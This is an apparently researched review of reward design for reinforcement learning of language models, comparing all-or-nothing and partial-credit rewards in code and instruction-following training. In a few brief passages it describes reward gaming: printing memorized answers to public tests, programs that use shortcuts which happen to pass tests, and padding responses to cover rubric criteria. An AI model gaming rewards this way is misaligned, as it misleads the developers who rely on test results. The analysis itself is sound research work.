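*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a much larger model, with 106 billion parameters. Before teaching it to answer questions by searching the web, the team had it try each candidate question eight times. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have been useless for training. Partial credit could help only with the unsolved ones, since a fully correct response earns the maximum under either rule. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the share of prompts a model always solves keeps growing during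 training. Late in a run, many groups of attempts therefore give no signal under either rule, because every attempt is fully correct.

These groups still use computing time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. These groups can also change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. These problems gave the model no advantages to learn from, so the updates came mainly from the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

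### Choosing prompts and resampling groups

The simplest remedy is to filter prompts by difficulty before training. For web search, Amazon's team kept questions that the model had solved one to three times in eight attempts. The team also removed questions the model could answer without searching. Together, the two filters reduced 36,614 candidates to about 2,200.

Filtering requires some sampling in advance and throws away prompts that the model could have learned from. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row. For competitive programming, Chang and colleagues therefore kept problems that the model had failed in all four trial attempts and removed only those it had solved every time.

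A prompt's difficulty also changes during training. Ellison and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would become useful by briefly training a copy of the model on 512 prompts and measuring success on every prompt before and after. They then gave more weight to prompts whose groups of responses had moved from all wrong toward a mix of right and wrong. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.7% to 39.5%. The method required extra sampling equal to 14.7% of the main run's responses. A developer who changes the model, group size or reward has to check the predictions again.

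Dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced, filters during training instead. The trainer generates more groups than it needs, drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that reported training steps don't count the discarded samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) generated up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25% to the computing time per step and hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked. In Ellison's comparison, it raised accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5%, or to 40.1% when combined with the predicted weights.

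*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects to dropping groups in which every response is wrong. On a hard prompt, most failures come from these groups and have zero advantage. Once the trainer drops the groups and resamples, every remaining failure has a negative advantage, while the rare successes get about the same advantage as before. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong responses it has seen instead of making the right ones more likely. This may overstate the problem, since the advantages in any group sum to zero with or without resampling.

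What dynamic sampling can't do is find successes where there are almost none. With a fixed group size it nearly always discards the hardest prompts, so training concentrates on those of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead draws more responses for harder prompts. If the trainer keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a success and a failure, the expected number of responses is

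$$\frac{1}{P(1-P)} - 1$$

according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. That is about 8 in case A and 3,125 in case B. Fixed groups of any size don't avoid this cost: *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that when success is rare, each mixed group costs at least 1/P responses on average. Larger groups make a signal more likely per prompt, but the trainer pays for it in extra responses.

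### When the model never succeeds

If P is practically zero, a difficulty filter removes the prompt, dynamic sampling never accepts it, and no feasible group is large enough to expect a success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this situation in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* using a puzzle in which the model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the center to a given endpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never solved.

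Ordinary training failed, as expected. So did three more elaborate methods:

- VinePPO rewards a reasoning step for raising the chance of eventual success. It estimates this chance by having the model finish the answer several times from before and after the step. All these attempts failed, so every step appeared worthless.
- Progress rewards do the same with another model finishing the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. This produced plenty of nonzero step rewards, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters.
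- Best-of-N training encourages varied attempts, in the hope that at least one succeeds. None did, and training was unstable unless a strong KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

Adding easier puzzles to the training set helped. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, with the same all-or-nothing reward. Other easier puzzles taught the wrong skills. With two branches of five nodes, the model often learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the developer didn't need to know the right difficulty in advance. This approach requires easier tasks that teach the right skills, plus the computing time to train on them.

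Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one kind of puzzle and one small model. The step rewards that failed were also estimates of final success, not partial credit for parts that a program can check. On programming problems, an attempt can pass some tests even when none passes them all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on problems it initially couldn't solve, rewarding individual tests first and full solutions later. After a long plateau, the model suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues, however, found that pass-rate rewards sped up early learning but didn't consistently help models solve additional problems.

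Another option is to start reinforcement learning from a stronger model. If the case B model first learned to get each field right 50% of the time, its chance of a perfect record would rise from 0.0003 to 0.03, and the chance that a group of 16 attempts gives a signal would rise from 0.005 to 0.40. Amazon's team first trained their model on about nine million example conversations from public datasets, partly to provide enough early successes for the later stages. That training was itself a substantial expense, since it ran on 512 GPUs.

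### Changing the instruction to fit the response

A response that fails one instruction may fully satisfy an easier one. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). Suppose the instruction requires two paragraphs, all in capital letters, with at least one date, and the response lacks only the date. HiR removes the date requirement and trains on the same response with a reward of 1. It also keeps the original instruction, with its reward of 0. The reward is still all-or-nothing, but the model trains on the same response as a success under one instruction and a failure under the other, and the difference between the two instructions identifies the missing constraint.

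For each instruction, the model writes six responses, and HiR selects two of the failed ones to replay. It scores each failure by adding the response's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty while writing it, to the share of constraints it satisfied, multiplied by a weight that grows by 5% per training step. The selection therefore favors variety early in training and nearly correct responses later.

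Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 16,000 instructions, each with more than five constraints. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint, averaged with equal weight over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | HiR, random selection | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
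| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

HiR beat partial credit by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Random selection achieved at least half of that gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting. The same judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded responses in both training and evaluation, which is a concern, but scores also rose on IFEval and IFBench, whose constraints a program can check.

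HiR can work even when P is near zero, as long as responses satisfy some of the constraints. But a constraint that the model never satisfies is deleted from every rewritten instruction, so training provides no successful example of it. The method also needs constraints that can be deleted separately, and a mathematics problem with one answer has none. For a failed action, it is often unclear what request it would have fulfilled. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a vision-language model watch a video of the failed attempt and infer a suitable instruction. A separate query then checks whether the robot carried it out.

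### When small differences count too much

Partial credit produces more signals, but GRPO can exaggerate small differences in score. Suppose a model produces 16 invoice records, 15 with two correct fields and one with three. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the best record gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were perfect and the other 15 had failed.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores is risky when the grader is unreliable, because it can magnify small differences that are only noise. Amazon's search training used a judge that gave partial credit and didn't always give the same answer the same score. Chang and colleagues therefore left out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, so a difference of 0.1 had a tenth of the effect of a difference of 1. In two runs that differed only in this choice, the run without division scored higher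 at every matched evaluation, with 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, keep the division but make three changes:

- They vary the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, within each group. This makes it less likely that all responses earn the same reward.
- They add a comparison with a fixed standard, a hypothetical model that satisfies each constraint half the time. For a response with reward R and n constraints, this second advantage is 2√n (R − 0.5).
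- They cap both advantages, at 1.25 for positive values and −2 for negative ones, and then combine them, usually giving the fixed comparison a weight of 20%.

The fixed comparison provides a training signal even when all responses get the same score. If every response satisfies one constraint out of five, each gets a combined advantage of about −0.32. If every response satisfies four out of five, each gets about +0.20, so training reinforces responses that all-or-nothing grading would count as failures. This could further bias the model toward partly correct outputs.

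Across two models and three benchmarks, training with the full method and eight responses per prompt raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with partial credit. Individual changes sometimes did better than the full combination. On IFEval, the fixed comparison alone brought Llama-3.2-3B to 62.5%, compared with 59.8% for the full method and 58.5% for ordinary GRPO. Varying the temperature helped most when there were few responses per prompt. With four, Gemma-2-2B satisfied every constraint on 30.6% of the researchers' own test prompts, slightly more than the 29.0% it reached with ordinary GRPO and eight responses.

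The method adds little computation but has several settings to tune. Raising the weight of the fixed comparison from 20% to 40% moved the model further from its starting point without a matching gain in reward. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tested only models with two and three billion parameters and trained them only on constraints that a program could check.

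## Which rule works better for training on code?

Code allows a direct comparison of the two rules because the same test results can be turned into either reward. Two studies from 2026 compared them in detail, and both found that training on the unweighted pass rate brought no lasting advantage over the all-or-nothing reward. One of the studies also tried a weighted form of partial credit, which beat both of the other rewards.

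### From graded failures to all-or-nothing rewards

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) graded failed programs by how far they got. A program earned −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed at least one test, and +1 if it passed every test. A program therefore got some credit for running, but one that failed one test in twenty got the same −0.3 as one that failed all twenty. The method then subtracted the reward of a comparison program, which the same model wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. If the comparison program crashed, a program that ran but gave wrong answers ended up with −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training made it more likely. The model had few successes to learn from at the time, and even after training it solved only a little over 2% of the problems in the APPS benchmark on its first try.

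By 2025 the starting models were much stronger, and several developers chose the stricter all-or-nothing rule. DeepSeek used it for R1, according to Xiaomi, and Luo, Tan and colleagues used it for DeepCoder, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its starting model already solved 53% of the problems on the first attempt in their test set from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Training raised that to 60.6%.

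DeepCoder's developers rejected partial credit because they feared reward hacking, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says the stricter rule was meant to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. A program that prints memorized answers to three of twenty tests would earn 0.15 under a pass-rate reward and nothing under the all-or-nothing one. The argument is sensible, but neither article mentions a training run with partial credit, so DeepCoder's good results don't show how well a pass-rate reward would have worked.

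All-or-nothing grading also needs cleaner tests, because one wrong test makes a problem impossible to solve. Luo and colleagues found flawed or missing tests in some popular datasets, and kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* reports that the team filtered some problems by difficulty before training, to avoid the overhead of dynamic sampling.

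Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a later model trained on the same 24,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. After the usual normalization within each group, these rewards are equivalent to 1 and 0. All-or-nothing grading can also take less computation. These problems have hundreds of tests on average, and a single failure determines the reward, so a grader can run the hardest tests first and stop as soon as one fails. Calculating a pass rate requires running them all. Nous Research considered this shortcut but decided that launching a separate container for each test would add too much overhead. According to Together AI, DeepCoder's developers also extended the all-or-nothing rule to tasks in whole code repositories.

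Xiaomi instead gave partial credit when training MiMo, using olympiad-style "soft" and "strict" rewards, because it was concerned that a model might never earn any reward on hard problems under the all-or-nothing rule. Li and colleagues note that Xiaomi evaluated the idea only briefly, as one component of a larger training recipe. They make a similar point about PRIME and CURE, two other systems from 2025 that used pass rates. PRIME also trains a model to reward intermediate steps, and in CURE one model learns to write both programs and tests. The effect of the pass-rate reward was not tested separately for either system.

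### A controlled comparison

In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported on pairs of training runs that differed only in the reward. They used three open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, which reason at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. The training set had 3,521 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode. In each of 768 updates, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems.

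All three models were trained with GRPO. The DeepSeek model was also trained with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the results on 403 held-out problems, in percent.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
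|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass-rate run was clearly ahead early on, but the lead disappeared as training continued. With RLOO, the early lead was smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger with GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce.

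At the end of training, three of the four pairs were practically tied on pass@1, and Qwen3-4B scored 2.2 points higher with the all-or-nothing reward. On pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs is fully correct, the models trained with the pass-rate reward scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in every pair. If partial credit had taught the models to solve harder problems, one would expect their pass@16 to be higher.

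Models trained with the two rewards also solved nearly the same problems. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the two runs agreed on 97% of the training problems. On the test set, both runs solved 216 problems and neither solved 164. The all-or-nothing run alone solved 15, and the pass-rate run alone solved 8.

A split of 15 to 8 is weak evidence that one reward is better, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the two were equally good. The pass@16 gap points the same way in all four pairs, but they share the same test problems and two of them share a starting model. Li and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. Their results are good evidence that pass rates don't help much in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they do harm.

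They then tried two ways of improving the pass-rate reward, again with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, imitating Xiaomi's soft reward. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate.

The other variant used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It finished with 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Switching seems to have removed the pass@16 deficit, but the early lead also disappeared.

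All these scores give credit only for programs that pass every test, which gives the all-or-nothing reward some advantage. If training on pass rates led to programs that still failed but passed more tests, neither pass@1 nor pass@16 would increase.

### Why more feedback did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that pass rates add little information to the all-or-nothing reward. This would happen if the tests for a problem were so closely related that programs tended to pass all of them or none. But among groups with any differences in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, and 47.2% of the individual programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

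They next tested whether these extra differences move the model toward correct programs. From an early stage of a pass-rate run, they took 392 problems on which none of the 16 programs was fully correct. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution to each. They then applied one small GRPO update using the 16 failed programs, which left the probability that the model would write that solution almost unchanged.

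For comparison, they added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group. The update then noticeably raised the probability of the correct solution, whichever reward they used. This is a rather easy comparison, because training on one version of a solution naturally makes a close copy more likely. The main measurement also depends on a solution from another model, and training could have made some other correct program more likely without affecting this one. Still, the result fits the final scores. On these groups, the all-or-nothing reward produces no update, and the pass-rate reward produces one that doesn't reliably move the model toward a correct solution.

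Li and colleagues applied the update for one program at a time. Within the same group, they often found that some updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely canceled.

In one of their examples, a program must take a grid of integers and return a new grid in which each cell is the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One program multiplies the whole grid into a single enormous integer and then divides it by each cell in turn. This works on small grids but is too slow for large ones, and the program passes 84% of the tests before it times out. Another program follows the same approach as a correct solution but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward makes the model more likely to write the brute-force program and less likely to write the nearly correct one, although the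 second needs only a small fix.

To find out how common such cases are, the study used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct solution and classify the mistake. A program counted as helpful if it was close to the solution and a small fix would probably repair it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on shortcuts that happened to satisfy the tests. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

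That percentage depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. The original instructions told DeepSeek-R1 each program's pass rate, and leaving this out lowered the percentage to 42%. Using stricter instructions or GPT-5.4 as the judge lowered it to between 21.5% and 39%. Another measure varied less across judges and instructions. In 29 to 37% of groups with both kinds of program, the best harmful one passed more tests than the best helpful one.

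The definition of harmful is also debatable, because it would include a program that has only a small bug but uses a valid algorithm different from the reference solution's. Whatever the exact percentages, the number of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how much work it would take to fix it.

### Giving less weight to easy tests

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues instead blamed the fact that pass rates count mostly easy tests. They measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test before training. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large set of contest problems, more than 90% of the tests were ones the model already passed at least 80% of the time. The shares in two other datasets were 57% and 58%. Tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

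With so many easy tests, a program can score well by passing a few more of them than the other programs do, even if it makes no progress on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore designed VeRPO, a method that recalculates the weight of every test each time the model attempts a problem. Let ρⱼ be the share of programs in the rollout group that pass test j. The weight of the test is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N_j}$$

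apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The denominator Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. A test with exactly the same pass rate counts as 1 toward it, and the count falls smoothly toward 0 as the pass rates move apart. Dividing by Nⱼ means that a large cluster of equally easy tests has about as much total weight as a single test of that difficulty would have.

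If a problem has nine easy tests that 90% of the programs pass and one hard test that only 10% pass, the numerator is 0.165 for each easy test and 0.819 for the hard one. Dividing by Nⱼ, which is 9 for the easy tests and 1 for the hard one, gives weights of 0.018 and 0.819. These weights determine how a slow program that passes all nine easy tests compares with an efficient but buggy one that passes the hard test and three easy ones.

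| Reward | Slow program | Efficient, buggy program | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Difficulty weights only | 1.49 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

(The all-or-nothing average assumes that no program in the group passes all ten tests.) The pass rate and the simple difficulty weights reinforce the slow program, because it scores above the average. Only VeRPO's weights reinforce the efficient one. They would correct some of the reversals that Li and colleagues found, but not all. If the bug made the efficient program fail every test, that program would score zero under any weights.

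Wang and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, which is that easy tests inflate the group's average reward, so a program that passes a hard test may still score below average. In their example, there are 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and one hard test passed by 20%. With difficulty weights alone, a program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones gets a negative advantage. But its advantage is negative because it passes five fewer easy tests than average. If it passed 95 of them, its advantage would be clearly positive. A test that every program passes raises each reward and the average equally, so it doesn't affect the advantage. Easy tests cause trouble when programs differ on them and there are enough of them for those differences to outweigh progress on the hard tests.

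VeRPO combines this partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. Each attempt received its own weighted score. The whole sequence received the all-or-nothing reward if the final program passed every test. This reward was reduced by 5% for each attempt, so it was 0.95 for success on the first attempt and 0.81 on the fourth. VeRPO calculates an advantage from each reward and adds the two, without dividing by the standard deviation. The method added only about 0.1 seconds to each training iteration.

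The training set had about 7,400 problems with an average of 104 tests each. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-8B, in percent, with up to four attempts per problem.

| Training reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, ordinary GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate only | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2 | 30.3 |
| VeRPO's weights only | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| VeRPO's all-or-nothing part only | 34.7 | 30.6 |
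| All-or-nothing part plus pass rate | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| All-or-nothing part plus difficulty weights | 35.1 | 30.6 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 |

On the Codeforces contest problems, the full VeRPO method beat ordinary GRPO by 8.8 points. VeRPO's all-or-nothing part alone reached 34.7%, so about 3 of those points don't come from partial credit. Adding partial credit based on the plain pass rate raised that score by about one point, while using the calibrated weights instead raised it by almost six. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowered the full method's score from 40.4% to 38.1%.

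Wang and colleagues write that difficulty weights alone did worse than ordinary GRPO, but in their own Codeforces results the weights scored higher, at 35.2% against GRPO's 31.6%. The two were nearly tied on LiveCodeBench, where gains were generally much smaller and the full method beat GRPO by only 2.6 points.

The size of the improvement also depends on when one measures it. In the training curves, ordinary GRPO peaked at about 34% on Codeforces, above its 31.6% in the final comparison, while VeRPO peaked at about 40%. Their peaks were therefore about 6 points apart, compared with 8.8 points in the final comparison.

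Wang and colleagues also tried VeRPO on Qwen3-4B, where it raised the average score from 52.3% to 55.9%. The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench (6.3 points) than on Codeforces (2.9 points), whereas the 8-billion-parameter model gained more on Codeforces. The method helped both models, which is reassuring, but the gain on any single benchmark may be partly luck.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies agree that using the plain pass rate as the reward brings little or no improvement over the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues found that it changed pass@1 by between −2.2 and +0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues found changes of −2.2 points on Codeforces and −0.9 on LiveCodeBench. The studies appear to conflict on modified versions of the pass-rate reward. Li and colleagues gained nothing from weighting tests by difficulty or from combining the two rewards in stages, while VeRPO,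 which uses both weights and a combination, worked.

Li and colleagues set the weights differently, however. They sorted each problem's tests into thirds by difficulty and gave the hardest third the most weight. Suppose 95 of 100 tests are about equally easy and five are hard. The hardest third will then contain the five hard tests and 28 easy ones with slightly lower pass rates. Such a reward would behave much like the plain pass rate because most of its extra weight would go to easy tests, and in their experiment it did behave that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Xiaomi hadn't published enough detail for them to reproduce its reward exactly, so their result doesn't count strongly against Xiaomi's version either.

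Their weights also stayed fixed throughout training, so a test that was hard at the start kept its high weight even after the model had learned to pass it. VeRPO lowers the weight of such a test as more programs pass it. However, its estimate of difficulty is noisier, because with one attempt per response the estimate comes from only ten programs.

The methods also combined the two rewards differently. The two-stage schedule used only partial credit for the first third of training and only the all-or-nothing reward after that, while VeRPO uses both throughout. Its all-or-nothing reward favors programs that pass every test, even if partial credit favors others, and its partial credit still gives a signal on problems where no program passes every test.

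Perhaps the most important difference between the two studies is the number of attempts. Li and colleagues allowed one program per response. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested with a single attempt, VeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 points over six benchmark scores, compared with 3.1 points when the model had up to four attempts. With a single attempt, then, the two studies' results differ by little more than a point, which is within the range of differences that Li and colleagues found between their own runs.

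When a model makes several attempts at a problem, partial credit may also help by distinguishing better attempts from worse ones. The all-or-nothing reward covers the whole sequence, so a bad first program gets the same credit as the good one that eventually followed it. VeRPO's weighted score distinguishes the two. If this explains most of the gain, grading each attempt separately matters more than giving credit for partly correct programs. A training run with one all-or-nothing reward per attempt could separate these effects, but neither study included one.

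A cleaner test of the weights would use VeRPO's formula in Li and colleagues' setup, with one attempt per response and several random seeds. It would also help to try larger models. Both studies used mostly contest-style problems and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading models. A stronger model fails fewer problems completely, so partial credit can help less often, but its developers can also give it harder problems.

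### When no program passes

The case for partial credit should be strongest when a model almost never writes a correct program. Sijwali and Saha (2026) started from this problem in *SecureCodeRL*. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters on contest problems, and between 1.3% and 14.3% of the programs passed every test. About 60% of the failures gave wrong output, and about 25% printed nothing, sometimes because the program calculated a result but didn't print it.

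Their reward gave a program 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if it ran without an error and 0.6 if it printed anything. The remaining 0.4 depended on the share of tests passed. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested it on 20 problems. In the best run, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, and one program passed at least one test, up from none.

This is very weak evidence. The result amounts to one program, two other runs lowered the share of valid programs to 15% and 25%, and no run used an all-or-nothing reward for comparison. Useless programs can also score well, since printing any text gets more than half of the maximum reward. Sijwali and Saha call the experiment a pilot study and list the missing comparison as future work.

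The warm-up in *RL Grokking Recipe* is better evidence for partial credit. It used the same kind of two-stage schedule that brought Li and colleagues no benefit, yet the model reached near-perfect accuracy. The choice of problems probably explains the difference. *RL Grokking Recipe* used synthetic tasks, none of which the model could solve at the start. The models in Li and colleagues' experiments could already solve many of their contest problems, and learning from those may have helped them with the harder ones. In that case, a warm-up on pass rates saves some time early in training but doesn't teach the model anything it wouldn't have learned anyway.

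## Which rule works better for instructions and rubrics?

In code, each part is a test that a program passes or fails. Instructions and rubrics are more varied. A user may want exactly three paragraphs or a friendly tone, and a medical rubric may list facts that would improve an answer but aren't necessary. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a choice between all-or-nothing rewards, which are sparse, and averages, which are ambiguous because very different responses can get the same score. Direct comparisons have had conflicting results about which problem is worse.

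### Meta's comparison

*AdvancedIF*, which researchers at Meta published in November 2025, includes a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote the prompts and the criteria, which average six to ten per conversation, depending on the category. Some prompts are single requests with at least six instructions, and some come at the end of a conversation whose earlier instructions still apply. Others depend on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

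The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models, on a separate set of prompts. One fine-tuned copy of Maverick wrote the criteria for these prompts and another judged the responses. Each of the three runs used a different reward: all-or-nothing, partial credit, or the half-and-half hybrid. The table shows the percentage of benchmark responses that satisfied every criterion.

| Reward | Single requests | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Average, as printed |
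|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The researchers conclude that stricter rewards work better, since the printed averages rise with strictness. But the hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the printed 55.7. The printed figure matches the hybrid's score on single requests, so someone may have copied it into the wrong column. If the three scores are right, the hybrid did worst, and the averages no longer rise with strictness.

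The partial-credit row is also odd. Partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward by 8 points on multi-turn conversations, yet it left the model 11 points worse on single requests than before training. In every other result in the paper, including those for nine configurations of other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, models score higher on single requests than on multi-turn conversations. The paper may have swapped the two partial-credit scores, in which case the all-or-nothing reward won in all three categories. If the scores are correct, the size of the all-or-nothing reward's overall lead depends on the averaging method. The paper weights the categories equally, although there are 736 multi-turn conversations and 402 single requests. Weighting every conversation equally reduces the lead from 4.5 points to 2.0.

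The benchmark gives credit only for full success, which favors the all-or-nothing reward, as pass@1 does in code. The paper doesn't report the share of individual criteria satisfied. The researchers also suggest that the judge's mistakes do more harm under partial credit. This isn't obvious, because one wrong verdict among eight changes the partial-credit mean by only 0.125 but can change the all-or-nothing product from 1 to 0. They call the comparison preliminary, which seems fair.

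### A comparison with the opposite result

In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied constraints on particular segments of a response, such as a word limit for every paragraph. They wrote roughly 17,000 training instructions, averaging five constraints each. The judge could check a constraint by writing a small program to count the relevant items in the response. They trained two open models with GRPO, sampling eight responses per instruction. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint, for their own test set and three public benchmarks.

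| Model and reward | Own test set | IFEval | IFBench | IFHierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 5.2 | 81.7 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 10.5 | 85.4 | 47.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, partial credit | 12.8 | 85.8 | 48.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 7.2 | 85.0 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing | 14.2 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, partial credit | 17.7 | 88.4 | 51.0 | 20.5 |

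Partial credit scored higher in all eight comparisons, even though these scores count only full success. Its average lead was 1.1 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger one. Some individual differences are tiny. For example, its 0.3-point lead on IFBench with the smaller model is a difference of one prompt out of 300.

The likely reason is that Qwen3-4B rarely earned an all-or-nothing reward. It initially satisfied every constraint on only 5% of the test prompts. Even if it had a 5% chance on each training prompt, only about a third of its groups of eight responses would contain a success. Llama 4 Maverick fully satisfied about half of the *AdvancedIF* prompts before training, and at that rate nearly every group of eight would provide a signal. Wen and colleagues also found that, throughout training, two responses in a group earned identical rewards much less often with partial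 credit.

Sparsity can't be the whole explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model started with slightly more successes than the smaller one, so it should have benefited less from partial credit, but it benefited more. Zhang and colleagues' models started with full success about as often as Maverick did, and partial credit still did slightly better than the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues found that the better reward could change with the pair of constraints they combined. The choice between the two plain rules seems to change scores by a few points, and nobody can yet reliably predict which rule will do better.

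### Adding criteria to an all-or-nothing reward

Chang and colleagues at Amazon also used an all-or-nothing reward to train their Rufus-Air model to follow instructions. About half of the training prompts were single requests with two to six constraints that a program could check. The rest were conversations that averaged 2.7 criteria each, some checked by programs and some by a judge. Another model generated these conversations to make the assistant fail, for example by revising earlier requirements or adding distractions.

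The model earned the reward only if it satisfied every criterion. To keep this achievable, the team dropped any prompt on which a strong teacher model failed four times in a row, which should remove most contradictory instructions. The team also dropped prompts that the model being trained already satisfied more than 80% of the time.

After 90 training steps, the full-success rate had risen from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench and from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF. The score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. These results show that all-or-nothing grading can work well when the model starts out fairly capable and each prompt has only a few criteria, but not whether it works better than partial credit, which the team didn't try on the same data.

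Chang and colleagues deliberately left out criteria that were desirable but not required. When they included some of these, for about ten criteria per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive responses to cover as many criteria as possible. With only the required criteria, final responses became shorter during training. A likely reason is that extra text adds no reward when every criterion is a requirement, and it can break a word limit or include something the user wanted to avoid. However, the team changed both the number and the kind of criteria, so it isn't clear which change caused the padding, and they give no figures for it.

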